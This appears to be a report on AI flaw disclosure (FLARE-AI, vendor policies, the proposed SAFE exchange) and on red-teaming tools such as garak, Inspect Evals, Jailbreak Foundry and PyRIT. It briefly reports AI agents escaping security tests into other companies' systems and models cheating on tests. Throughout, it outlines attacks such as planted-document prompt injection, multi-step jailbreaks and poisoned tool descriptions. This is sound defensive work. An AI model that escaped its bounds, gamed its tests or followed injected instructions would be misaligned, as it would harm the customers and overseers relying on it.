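FLARE-AI requires reporters to fill in only six fields, but they can fill in up to 30. It then produces a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. Reporters can download the file without sending it to anyone, and the site keeps no copy by default. To send it on, they choose from a list of suggested recipients. If the report names a particular model, for example, the list includes the model's developer.

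Longpre and colleagues built the tool with help from CERT/CC, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face (which hosts AI models), the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They report that several of these organisations have committed to connect to it. When the tool launched on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues called it a demo and said it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, so a company that a researcher selects may not receive the report.

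CERT/CC is one of the connected recipients. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports can go straight into VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. CERT/CC staff review each report, contact the affected companies if the flaw warrants it, and can issue a CVE identifier. This could help a lot with flaws that affect more than one company, because CERT/CC has already brought rival suppliers together.

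Making reports easier to file will also produce more of them. In the WIRED article *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence warned of a flood of reports, many of them not serious. Security researchers who tried the form expected many near-duplicate reports, in which slightly different prompts exposed the same flaw. The CVE Program's experience in 2026 suggests that these concerns are justified.

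Chowdhury also thought that reporting schemes need backing from credible organisations. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 would give that role to NIST, requiring it to develop standards for flaw reports and run a central database. But NIST had cut back its work on CVE records two months earlier, so it would presumably need more staff.

Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Most of the experts they consulted came from North America and Europe, so the tool may work less well for researchers elsewhere.

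### What AI vendors accept

A researcher who finds the right form may still have their report rejected. Piao and colleagues studied the written policies of 264 AI vendors from product lists by the market research company Gartner. They looked for the policies on vendors' websites, on bug-bounty platforms and through search engines.

Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel for 96 of the vendors, or 36%. About 40% paid for valid reports, 16% had a disclosure policy but offered no money, and the rest gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 vendors had policies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers split the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. To check the labels, two researchers independently coded 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

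The table gives the number of times policies accepted or excluded some common types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
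| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most willing to accept flaws with familiar security consequences, such as exposed data. They were also eager to receive reports of model extraction, probably because it threatens their intellectual property. The researcher with the planted document would therefore do better to describe the leaked address first and then explain the prompt injection.

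Vendors gave several reasons for rejecting reports. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. That wouldn't justify ignoring the planted document, because the person who plants it is not the customer whose data leaks. Eight vendors excluded reports that did not demonstrate enough impact, and seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for the product. Five cited problems with reproducing the flaw. This last reason is hard to defend for language models, because an attacker can keep retrying an attack that works one time in twenty, even though it will fail in most demonstrations.

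Most vendors leave it unclear whether they accept reports of AI flaws. Piao and colleagues class 115 vendors as "silent" because their policies don't mention AI flaws. Of the 103 classed as "restrictive", only seven expressly refuse AI reports, and the other 96 have no reporting channel. The remaining 46 give at least some guidance on AI reports, though eight of them send these to a separate, unpaid channel.

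Vendors whose policies don't mention AI may still act on reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy but still fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. And 49 of these vendors use bounty platforms that let researchers select an AI category when they file. But a researcher can't know in advance how such a vendor will respond, or whether it will threaten legal action. Two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI promised some legal protection for good-faith research, compared with 18% of those that did not.

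Reporting a flaw is harder when a vendor builds its product on another company's model, because the vendor may be unable to fix the model and the researcher may not know whose model it is. Piao and colleagues recommend that these vendors either forward reports to the model's supplier or name the supplier and point researchers to its policy.

The study followed policy changes only until August 2025, and vendors revise these documents often. At least twenty companies made AI-related changes in 2024, so the exact counts are probably out of date. The counts were also small, with only 14 mentions of prompt injection across the policies.

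### Whether model flaws need their own process

These inconsistent policies stem from a disagreement about whether model flaws belong in the system built for software vulnerabilities. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that model flaws need their own process. They define a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. This is narrower in one way than Longpre and colleagues' definition, because someone first has to write down what the model is for.

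Their main argument is that people expect models to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed emails may need only routine retraining. But a simple method for getting any email past the filter is worth reporting. Some failures are also so serious that even one is unacceptable. Because some errors are expected, a reviewer often needs statistical evidence to tell a flaw from an ordinary error, whereas a reviewer of conventional software can usually check whether the faulty code is there.

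Cattell and colleagues also point to harms that the usual definition of a vulnerability leaves out. For example, an independent auditor might confirm that a hiring model is fair to the groups covered by the audit, and someone might later find bias against a group it didn't cover. No attacker is involved and no data has leaked, but the people affected need to know, and the developer should have a chance to fix the problem.

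In the proposed process, developers would publish an extended model card, a document that describes the model's intended uses and limits. Researchers would report behaviour that falls outside what the card describes, automated checks would help reproduce the problem, and an independent panel would settle disputes. A developer could try to avoid criticism by defining the model's purpose very narrowly, so the proposal allows the scope to expand to common uses the developer did not foresee.

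Organisers tried a version of this at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference. Participants received model cards and submitted reports with statistical evidence, and an independent panel ruled on disputes. Longpre and colleagues consider this proof that the process is feasible. It is less clear whether a company would accept an outside panel's ruling about its main product while under scrutiny from lawyers and customers.

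The CVE Program leans towards the opposing view, that a violated security property is a vulnerability whatever its cause. Piao and colleagues point out that vendors' policies fit this view fairly well, since vendors most readily accept AI flaws that the policy describes by their security consequences. On this view, much of what is new about AI is that people expect companies to prevent more kinds of harm, whereas they don't expect the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the grammar of an abusive letter.

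That reply is convincing for the leaked address but much less so for the bias example. A process limited to security would also miss many of the problems that reach the public. Piao and colleagues examined 320 incidents involving vendors in their sample and found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up about 41%. The true share is probably smaller, because the incidents came from a database that relies heavily on news reports, but it would still be substantial.

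Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, takes a middle position in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It treats a flaw as a security vulnerability, and gives developers advance warning, if the flaw is reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, likely to help malicious people cause harm soon, and feasible to fix with a specific technical change. These vulnerabilities include a few severe safeguard failures, such as jailbreaks that work almost everywhere. Transluce calls most other problems with a model's conduct "behavioral flaws" and handles them separately.

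The requirement for a fix is the weak point, because CVE's rules allow a record for a vulnerability that nobody can yet fix, and users may need a warning most when no fix exists. Even if no technical change would stop the retailer's model from following planted instructions, the leak is still a security problem, and the retailer can remove the assistant's access to email.

Using both processes seems best. The software vulnerability system has identifiers, experienced coordinators and an established audience, so it makes sense to report any flaw there that breaks a security property in a shared product. Bias, invented refund policies and much harmful output need to be reported elsewhere. Jailbreaks will remain contentious, because whether they break a security property depends largely on what the vendor promised. AVID has paused its own vulnerability records until practitioners agree on a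 definition, and these differences suggest that agreement may take a while.

### Flaws that nobody reports

Neither survey can show how many flaws go unreported. Forms and policies can show why a researcher might give up on reporting a flaw, but not how many did. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, wrote that many researchers either keep flaws to themselves or tell only one developer, and blamed a lack of legal protection and of any system for distributing reports. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon also thinks many flaws have probably gone unreported, but neither source gives a number.

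A survey could estimate how many flaws go unreported by asking a broad sample of testers how many they had found in the past year and how many they had reported, though some would be reluctant to answer. Report counts alone can't provide this estimate, because a company that received 100 reports could have missed ten other flaws that people had found, or ten thousand.

Policies also give little indication of what happens after a report arrives. About 65% of the policies that mention AI include a commitment on response times, but Piao and colleagues could not check whether vendors keep it. Ten vendors ran private bounty programmes that only invited researchers could see.

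Counts of known AI incidents depend on how an incident is defined. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on a definition as of July 2025. Its working definition includes near misses, where harm could have happened but did not. Longpre and colleagues count only events that led to harm, loss or a policy violation. If a filter stopped an agent from sending out a customer's file, one database might count that as an incident and another might not.

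Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks near misses would be the most valuable thing to share (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Companies rarely publish anything about an agent that tested a boundary and failed to cross it. Krell also argued that when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". This is slightly overstated, since the system the model got into may well have a fixable flaw. But other companies couldn't learn from a record of that flaw why the agent went looking for it.

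### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In August 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposed way to share such cases, and asked for public comments. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including NVIDIA, Cisco and Hugging Face, wrote the draft. They modelled the exchange on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports so that the whole industry can learn from them.

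The proposal followed incidents in which AI agents escaped from security tests and got into other companies' systems. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the draft terms. Members would report cases where an AI system accessed someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that this was unauthorised, as well as certain near misses. Because "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", a company would have to report such an event even if its agent believed it was in a simulation.

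Members would also keep the evidence, including prompts, tool calls and the agent's permissions. They would send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive reports that customers would also hear of a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours. The confidential stage might encourage companies to be frank, but registries and the public would wait for the later reports, which might contain much less detail.

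The draft includes no formal legal protection for companies that disclose damaging facts about themselves. Julien Soriano of NVIDIA told Axios that there had been very little pushback, but NVIDIA helped write the proposal, and agreeing with it is easier than handing over the records of an embarrassing failure. OpenAI and Anthropic are not members of the alliance, although their models were behind the best-known incidents. *AI security has to be built in the open*, from the Open Secure AI Alliance, still listed SAFE as a request for comments in early September.

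If the exchange goes ahead, its members may also publish reusable tests based on what they learn. A company could then check its own agent for a failure that happened elsewhere, without knowing whose agent had failed.

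## How shared test catalogues are built and maintained

If SAFE's members publish tests, someone will have to keep them working. A test calls a model that its provider can change at any time, depends on software that other people maintain, and relies on an evaluator that may be wrong.

Five open-source projects take different approaches to building shared test catalogues. garak, from the chip company NVIDIA, and Inspect Evals, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), collect finished tests. Jailbreak Foundry, a research system, writes tests from published papers. Microsoft's PyRIT and Promptfoo, a start-up's tool, mostly supply methods for generating attacks, and teams use these methods to make their own tests.

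### The parts of garak

Leon Derczynski first released garak in June 2023, according to Wikipedia's *Garak (software)*. Version 0.18.0, the current release in early December 2026, has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. The probes cover jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leaks, false claims and attacks on the software that receives a model's output. Some send fixed text, while others adapt to the target's replies.

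To scan its support assistant, the retailer's team would first put the assistant's web address in a short settings file so that garak's generator can connect to it. garak then runs every active probe unless the team narrows the choice. It collects five responses to each prompt by default, so a probe with 40 prompts would produce 200 responses. Optional plugins called buffs can paraphrase, translate or otherwise alter the prompts before garak sends them. A harness then matches the responses with the detectors each probe needs.

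The maintainers try to keep an attack's technique separate from its goal. garak's *Writing a Probe* asks contributors to name a probe after its technique, such as swapping characters, and leave the harmful content out of the name. Some newer probes can apply one technique to whichever goals the user selects, which helps teams with their own definitions of failure.

Each probe also has tags that link it to other classifications, including OWASP's Top 10, AVID, CWE and the EU AI Act. The retailer could run only the probes tagged with OWASP's entry for prompt injection, or group all its results under OWASP's headings. But Derczynski and colleagues warn that different groupings give different top-level results and concentrate the failures in different places. Tags also don't show how much of a category the probes cover, so a perfect result on an OWASP entry with three probes would look as reassuring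 as one on an entry with fifty.

### Which probes to run first

Running every probe takes time and money, so garak's maintainers sort probes into four tiers. The project's guide gives three reasons to rank a probe higher: a successful attack would indicate a security risk, the setup that makes the attack dangerous is common, or the probe tests resistance to deliberately hostile prompts.

A low pass rate (the share of responses in which the attack failed) on a Tier 1 probe may be a problem in itself. Tier 2 results mainly show whether a model is falling behind its competitors. Tier 3 probes matter only for certain uses. Tier 9 holds duplicates, deprecated probes, probes with unstable results and probes that don't involve an attack.

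Similar probes can be in different tiers. NVIDIA's *Probe Reference* assigns Tier 1 to a probe that asks a model for raw terminal codes, which can disrupt the program displaying its output, and Tier 3 to a probe that asks for the same codes in escaped form. The tiers also can't reflect a particular company's setup. A probe that checks whether a model will output an antivirus test code is in Tier 9, but the retailer should run that probe if it has put a virus scanner in front of its assistant.

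The current tiers focus on how well models resist attack. The guide also suggests definitions centred on deployed systems, under which any Tier 1 pass rate below 100% could mean there is an exploitable vulnerability. These definitions suit the retailer better, because an assistant that gives away a customer's address once in every twenty attempts isn't secure, even though a 95% pass rate might be excellent for a model.

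### Scoring relative to other models

A pass rate of 30% could be very poor or typical, depending on the attack. garak therefore compares each result with those of a reference group of models, which its developers call a "bag". According to garak's *Calibration*, they want recent models in three size ranges, with no more than two from the same provider, and prefer models with open weights because these are easiest to test.

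For each combination of probe and detector, garak takes the target's pass rate *p*, subtracts the group's mean pass rate *μ*, and divides by the standard deviation *σ*, which measures how widely the group's results vary:

*z* = (*p* − *μ*) / *σ*

Suppose the target passes 30% of the time, the group's mean is 20%, and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points. The target's *z*-score is +2, which counts as much better than average in garak, although the attack still works 70% of the time. Conversely, a target that passes 97% of the time gets a *z*-score of −2.5 if the group averages 99.5% with a standard deviation of 1 point. If every model in the group has the same pass rate, the standard deviation is zero and the formula fails, so the developers set a minimum standard deviation.

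The preference for open-weight models makes the comparison less useful for some products. A company testing a hosted model behind several filters may be comparing it with models that have no such filters. The company would then learn little from a good *z*-score about how its product compares with its real competitors.

garak's *Reporting* describes another measure, hit@*k*, which asks whether at least one of *k* attempts with the same prompt succeeds and averages the answer over all the prompts. If one in five responses to a prompt is a success for the attacker, that prompt scores 20% at hit@1, 40% at hit@2 and 100% at hit@5.

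In the earlier example, the retailer's team tried five poisoned documents four times each and saw three leaks, an attack success rate of 15%. Hit@4 is 20% if all three leaks came from one document and 60% if they came from three different documents. The attack success rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the assistant is vulnerable to more of the documents.

### Why scores belong to one version

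For users who need a single number, garak can combine its results into a score called the TBSA. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* sets out the calculation. Each pass rate and each *z*-score gets a grade from 1 (awful) to 5 (great), and garak keeps the lower of the two grades for each combination of probe and detector. It then takes the harmonic mean of the Tier 1 grades, *H*₁, and of the Tier 2 grades, *H*₂. A harmonic mean gives low grades more influence than an ordinary average does. The final score gives Tier 1 twice the weight of Tier 2 and ignores the other tiers:

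TBSA = (2*H*₁ + *H*₂) / 3

Suppose the retailer's assistant has three Tier 1 grades (5, 5 and 1) and two Tier 2 grades of 4. *H*₁ is 3 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1), or about 2.14, whereas the ordinary average would be 3.67. *H*₂ is 4, and the TBSA rounds to 2.8.

If the next version of garak adds a Tier 1 probe on which the assistant gets a 1, *H*₁ falls to about 1.67 and the TBSA to 2.4. Anyone comparing the two scores would think the assistant had become less secure, even though it hasn't changed and the new probe has only revealed an existing problem.

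Changes to existing parts of garak have similar effects. A corrected detector can turn passes into failures, and a new reference group changes the *z*-scores. Maintainers also move probes between tiers. One code change listed at Ecosyste.ms reset the tiers of several probes that test for replayed training data. Even within one version, a team can change its results by using a buff or choosing different probes.

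Garak's documentation says that "No garak score is stable over time" and that a newer version will most likely give a worse TBSA. It tells users to compare scores only when the version and configuration are the same. The tool that calculates the TBSA also produces a checksum, a short code, and if the checksums of two runs differ, their scores are definitely not comparable.

This would be a serious fault in a benchmark, but garak's maintainers describe it as "focused on discovery rather than benchmarking" in their contributor guide. The retailer can keep one old version and configuration to track its progress, and run the latest release to look for new problems. Its team needs to read the full report whichever version it uses. According to the documentation, relying on the TBSA instead of the report is a security risk, "without exceptions".

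### Getting a probe into garak

Every new probe takes maintainers' time and adds to the cost of a full scan, so the project doesn't accept them all. A contributor has to show that the probe differs from existing ones and that it works, using a research article or experiments. The probe should also have enough prompts to give a useful percentage, and the documentation suggests at least 30, which may come from templates.

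The contributor names the source of the attack, preferably an academic paper, though a blog or social media post will do. They also choose a detector, add tags, write documentation and supply automated tests. The maintainers review almost all code submissions and ask for changes when needed. They warn in their guide that they will struggle to merge code they don't understand from people they can't contact.

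Requiring evidence that an attack works keeps a lot of padding out of the catalogue, but it also slows the addition of new attacks. A probe for a newly discovered attack might have to wait for experiments, then for a reviewer and the next release.

### Inspect Evals and the cost of keeping everything together

AISI launched Inspect Evals in November 2024 with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* explains that organisations had been keeping their own versions of tests, which duplicated work and limited peer review. The new collection put dozens of tests in one software package that ran on Inspect AI, AISI's testing framework. Many of the tests measured abilities such as coding or mathematics rather than security.

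By mid-2025 the package had more than 70 tests. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the work each one took. Volunteers joined five-week programmes in which one manager supervised five to ten engineers. The engineers planned the new version of a test, converted the original research code and checked one another's work.

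The volunteers then ran the test on leading models and compared the results with published ones. They had to investigate any difference of more than 5%. Such differences were fairly common because papers left out details such as the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Full runs were often too expensive, so the volunteers used random samples, limited to $100 or 10–20% of the data. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that such samples can miss rare but important cases. People also had to repeat the manual checks whenever someone updated a test.

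By September 2025 the catalogue had more than 90 tests and too few people to maintain them. In a funding appeal, Arcadia Impact reported that it had asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff but would have 1.2. It expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most bug reports and code submissions promptly.

Users at AISI and CAISI complained that they had to check tests themselves before trusting them. Some tests crashed, and others failed silently because tools were badly configured or a model had found a way to cheat. A major update to software from Hugging Face stopped some tests from working. Other updates could change a test's behaviour without anybody noticing.

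These complaints fit the problems that Abbas and colleagues described, although a funding appeal is bound to stress a shortage of money. Silent failures are especially dangerous in security tests. If the simulated email tool in a leak test stops working, the agent can't send out customer data, and a careless evaluator will record that it resisted the attack.

### The move to a register

On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests. By then it had more than 120 evaluations, many with several tasks. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that contributors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it. Tests already in the package stay there and should continue to work.

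The maintainers had two main reasons for moving from one large collection to a register. First, a test often needs particular versions of other software to give the same results over time, and the versions that different tests need can conflict inside one package. Second, the maintainers couldn't check every submission thoroughly without making contributors wait. Helm, a project that packages software for server clusters, had already made the same change for similar reasons.

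Suppose the retailer's team wants to share its poisoned-document test, which uses invented customers. According to Inspect Evals' submission guide, the team puts the code in a public GitHub repository, builds it on Inspect AI and marks each task in a standard way. It then writes an `eval.yaml` file that describes the test and locates each task. The file must also contain a 40-character code for the exact version, or commit, that users should download. The team can include its own results.

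A tool checks this file and creates a documentation page from it. The team then submits both for review in a pull request, GitHub's term for a proposed change.

Each submission first goes through simple automated checks. These confirm that it adds no more than ten tests, that the file has the required fields, that the repository is public and that the commit exists. They also check for names already in use. If a check fails, the team has to fix the problem, because nobody can override it.

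Anthropic's model Claude then reviews the code for new tests and major changes. It checks that each task exists and has a dataset and a scorer, and that the description matches what the code does. It also looks for security problems, such as code that steals passwords or mines cryptocurrency, or a setup that would run a model's code directly on the user's computer. If Claude finds a test with a similar name, it gives a warning but doesn't block the submission.

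When Claude blocks a submission, the team can fix the code and try again. A maintainer can also waive the block, even for a security finding. If the team thinks Claude made a mistake, it can comment `/appeal`, which alerts the maintainers through Slack. The appeal is a request for human review and is much less formal than the CVE Program's dispute process.

### What the register gains and loses

The register avoids conflicts between software versions because users install each test separately, so an update to one can't break another. The commit also pins the test's own code to one version, which makes results easier to reproduce. Contributors no longer have to wait for overworked maintainers to check their methods in detail.

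The maintainers have given up much of their control over quality. The listed checks don't include running a new test on leading models and comparing the results with published ones. Claude can confirm that a scorer exists, but the scorer could still count refusals as successful attacks. The project's standards for validity and scoring are now only advice for new entries. A contributor can also change the results shown on a test's page without triggering another review by Claude.

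Pinning an entry to a specific commit also has drawbacks. If the retailer's team repairs a faulty evaluator, the register points to the old code until someone updates the entry. If the team deletes its repository, the entry's link stops working.

The Inspect Evals maintainers plan to show users how well each test meets the project's standards, and may later make some standards compulsory. The change seems reasonable for now, because users were already checking the tests themselves and the project never had enough staff to do it for them. Experienced evaluators will probably cope, but a small security team might wrongly assume that a listed test has passed the old checks.

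### Turning papers into runnable tests

Researchers publish new jailbreaks faster than most catalogues can add them. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the delay to manual work. An engineer has to understand the paper that describes an attack, rewrite the attack to fit the catalogue and check that it still performs as reported, so adding one can take weeks or months.

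Jailbreak Foundry gives most of this work to AI models. A planner reads the paper and turns it into a detailed specification, copying the attack's templates exactly. A coder then writes the program, using the original code as a guide if the researchers published it. An auditor compares the program with the specification line by line and sends back a list of differences. The coder and auditor repeat this until the auditor approves the program or they reach a limit. In the main experiments, each role used a model from a different company.

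The system then runs the attack under conditions as close as possible to the paper's and compares the success rates. If the new version's rate is more than 10 percentage points lower, another AI agent gets one chance to find out why and repair it.

Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks this way, in an average of 28 minutes each. For eight of them, the system had only the text of the paper. The new success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but individual differences ranged from 16 points below to 20 above. The typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points.

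The small average is also partly due to the design. Attacks that did much worse than the original got a second attempt, but those that did much better did not. The new version of the attack with the 20-point increase retried failed attempts more persistently than the original. A security team may welcome a stronger attack, even though it differs somewhat from the one in the paper.

In a comparison of five attacks, the average success rate was 66.5% when the system worked from the paper alone and 86.3% when it could also read the original code. Papers often leave out details such as default settings and when to retry, and a test written without them can make a model look safer than it is.

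The researchers next ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same harmful requests and the same evaluator (GPT-4o). OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average attack success rate, 9.13%, and half of the attacks never worked on it. But an attack called Mousetrap, which has the model reconstruct a disguised request in several steps, succeeded 82% of the time. Another, which hides the request inside a fictional report, succeeded 51.1% of the time. If the catalogue had left out those two attacks, the model's average would have been about 5% and its worst weaknesses would have been missed.

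GPT-5.1 showed a similar pattern, with an average attack success rate of 29.5% and rates for individual attacks from 0% to 94%. Every attack succeeded at least half the time against the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. An average therefore describes GPT-3.5 Turbo fairly well but is a poor guide to the two newer models.

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The 30 attacks are all text-only jailbreaks, so they wouldn't test whether a planted document could make the retailer's assistant send an email.

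### PyRIT and Promptfoo

Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), a framework for automating attacks on generative AI. A tester chooses a target and a goal, such as getting the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions, then selects an attack strategy. One strategy, Crescendo, starts with innocent requests and becomes more demanding as the conversation continues. Components called converters change the form of a prompt, and Microsoft's *User Guide* lists converters for text, audio, images and video. A scorer then judges the response.

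Testers can combine these parts in many ways. According to Microsoft's design notes, they can chain several converters, and a scorer can query another model before returning a result. With ten converters, a tester can make 90 ordered pairs before choosing a strategy.

Because of this flexibility, a customer learns very little from the statement "we tested it with PyRIT". Two teams using the same version may have run completely different attacks. If a model writes the attacks during the test, even the same team may get different ones the next day. A useful report would have to give the goals, strategy, converters, models and scorer. PyRIT stores the conversations and scores in a database, so a team can keep a record of each test.

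Promptfoo users list their targets and test cases in a settings file, and plugins generate attacks that the tool grades automatically (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, 2026). A team can keep the file with its application's code and rerun the tests after each change. Dheekonda and colleagues work for Dreadnode, which makes a competing tool, and argue that people need too much technical knowledge to use PyRIT, garak or Promptfoo.

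*Augustus*, another rival scanner, lists 119 plugins and 36 "strategies" for Promptfoo in its comparison table. These numbers aren't directly comparable with garak's 190 probes, because a plugin or probe may generate hundreds of prompts or only a few.

Finished tests and tools for making them are also becoming harder to tell apart. garak includes attacks that adapt to the target, and PyRIT now offers standard scenarios that teams can repeat. PyRIT 1.0.0, released in July 2026, added techniques from garak, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake. Dreadnode has taken some of its prompt transformations from PyRIT. Two tools that report the same result may therefore have used the same attack, so a team can't assume that their agreement is independent evidence.

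### Who owns and pays for the projects

Most of these projects depend on a large company or a government.

| Project | Who runs it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA, with outside contributors | NVIDIA supports it |
| Inspect Evals | AISI hosts it, and Arcadia Impact managed it in 2025 | AISI, with some charitable funding |
| Jailbreak Foundry | Researchers in Shanghai, Beijing and Melbourne | Chinese government research grants |
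| PyRIT | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Promptfoo | The start-up that OpenAI agreed to buy | Commercial customers, and OpenAI if it completes the purchase |

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (March 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to buy Promptfoo, founded in 2024, for an undisclosed price. OpenAI said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents. It also promised to keep improving the open-source tool, according to SecurityWeek.

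Microsoft and NVIDIA have also built their tools into their own products. Microsoft (2025) uses PyRIT in the testing agent for its Foundry platform, and NVIDIA's Auditor runs garak's probes. This gives the companies a reason to keep funding the work. Rubinlake's *Garak Assess* reports that NVIDIA has committed to contributing to garak long term and keeping its open-source licence.

The drawback is that all three companies sell AI products that their own tools can test. They decide which attacks to add first and which bugs to fix, and few customers would notice a missing attack. The companies may still be fair, and outsiders can read the code or start a separate version.

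Inspect Evals has less of a commercial conflict but has had less secure funding. Open Philanthropy supported its volunteer programme, and Arcadia Impact's 2025 appeal for $50,000 reached its target with help from individual grantmakers. Two of them, Neel Nanda and Marius Hobbhahn, thought a larger funder should take over, though Nanda gave the last $20,000. The collection needed this appeal even though government agencies were using it to test models at the time.

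### Keeping the tests working

All of these projects need to record which version of a test produced a result. In Inspect Evals, contributors should give a task a new version number if a change could affect its results. Register entries can also record the commit behind the published results, which may be older than the one users now download. According to garak's documentation, major and minor updates may not be able to read older report files, which gives users another reason to keep the software that produced them.

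Published attacks tend to become less useful as developers learn to block them, but old tests can still show whether an update has made an assistant vulnerable to a famous jailbreak again. garak moves many unwanted probes to Tier 9, where they remain available but users can ignore them. Deleting them would save some maintenance but make old results harder to repeat.

Evaluators need repairs as models change their style of answering. A keyword search that recognised refusals in 2023 may misread a more conversational refusal today. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how the project checks detectors against responses that people and AI models have already labelled. It measures precision, the share of flagged responses that really are successful attacks, and recall, the share of successful attacks that the detector flags. It then combines them into an F1 score:

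F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 of the labelled responses are successful attacks. A detector flags 80 responses, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60%, and its F1 score is 0.67. garak would rate this detector "good", although it misses 40 of the 100 successful attacks. A security team should therefore look at recall as well as the overall rating. Some detectors have no ratings, and garak calculates its error margins as if those detectors were perfect.

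Repairing an evaluator can also make old results impossible to compare with new ones. Jailbreak Foundry avoided this by using one evaluator, GPT-4o, for all ten models, but any systematic error in its scoring would affect the whole comparison. Keeping the responses, as garak does in its reports, is safest because a team can score them again after a repair.

Contributed code needs careful review because users run it on their own computers, often with access to paid accounts. garak requires contributors to sign off their changes and pass its automated tests. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* allows AI-written code but calls for a human to review and test it before submission.

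AI reviewers can themselves be attacked. Fang and colleagues warn that a paper or repository could contain hidden instructions aimed at the models that turn it into a test. Such instructions might also work on Claude when it reviews an entry for the register. Relying on a model to read untrusted text is awkward for a catalogue of prompt-injection tests, because many legitimate submissions will contain malicious instructions.

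Users also need to know where a test came from and whether anyone has altered it. garak's probes link to the paper or post that described the attack. The software itself is harder to trace, because PyPI, the main site for downloading Python packages, has no provenance record for either file in garak 0.18.0. PyPI does list a checksum for each file, so the retailer's team can confirm that its copy matches the one on the site, but the checksum can't show that NVIDIA built the file from its public code. A team that needs more certainty can inspect the code on GitHub and install garak from there.

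## How a team chooses tests for its own stack

Once the retailer's team has a copy of garak it trusts, it still has to decide which tests to run. garak and Inspect Evals offer hundreds, but none of them was written for this retailer's documents, prompts or email tool. Even running them all might miss an attack in which a planted document makes the assistant email out customer data.

The team can narrow its choice of tests in five steps. It lists the assistant's parts, looks up known vulnerabilities in the parts that have version numbers, and traces how text from outsiders could lead to an action. It then decides what would count as breaking each of the retailer's security rules and adapts general tests to the retailer's business.

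### Listing the parts

For ordinary software, a component inventory is mostly a list of packages and versions, which a program can produce. An AI assistant also has parts that package lists don't include, so someone has to ask about them.

Suppose the team writes down LangChain 1.2.3, the exact name of the hosted model, and the current system prompt. It also notes how the assistant reaches the model, because a provider's public chat website may have different filters from its API. For the document store, the team records who can add or edit files, and learns that suppliers can upload product leaflets through a web form. For the email tool, it records that the assistant can write to any address and that nobody approves the messages. It also records that the assistant keeps no memory between conversations, because this rules out some tests.

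The inventory should include each tool's description as well as its code. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent reaches tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, the model reads each tool's description as trusted text. An attacker who can alter a description can therefore steer the model without changing the tool's code.

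Some parts of the stack may not be on anyone's list. Yang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent note that individuals and small teams with little security expertise often set up AI servers and leave them open to untrusted networks. One of the retailer's developers might have installed Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computers, for a trial last year and forgotten about it. An intruder could use it even though the support assistant doesn't.

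### Matching versions to known vulnerabilities

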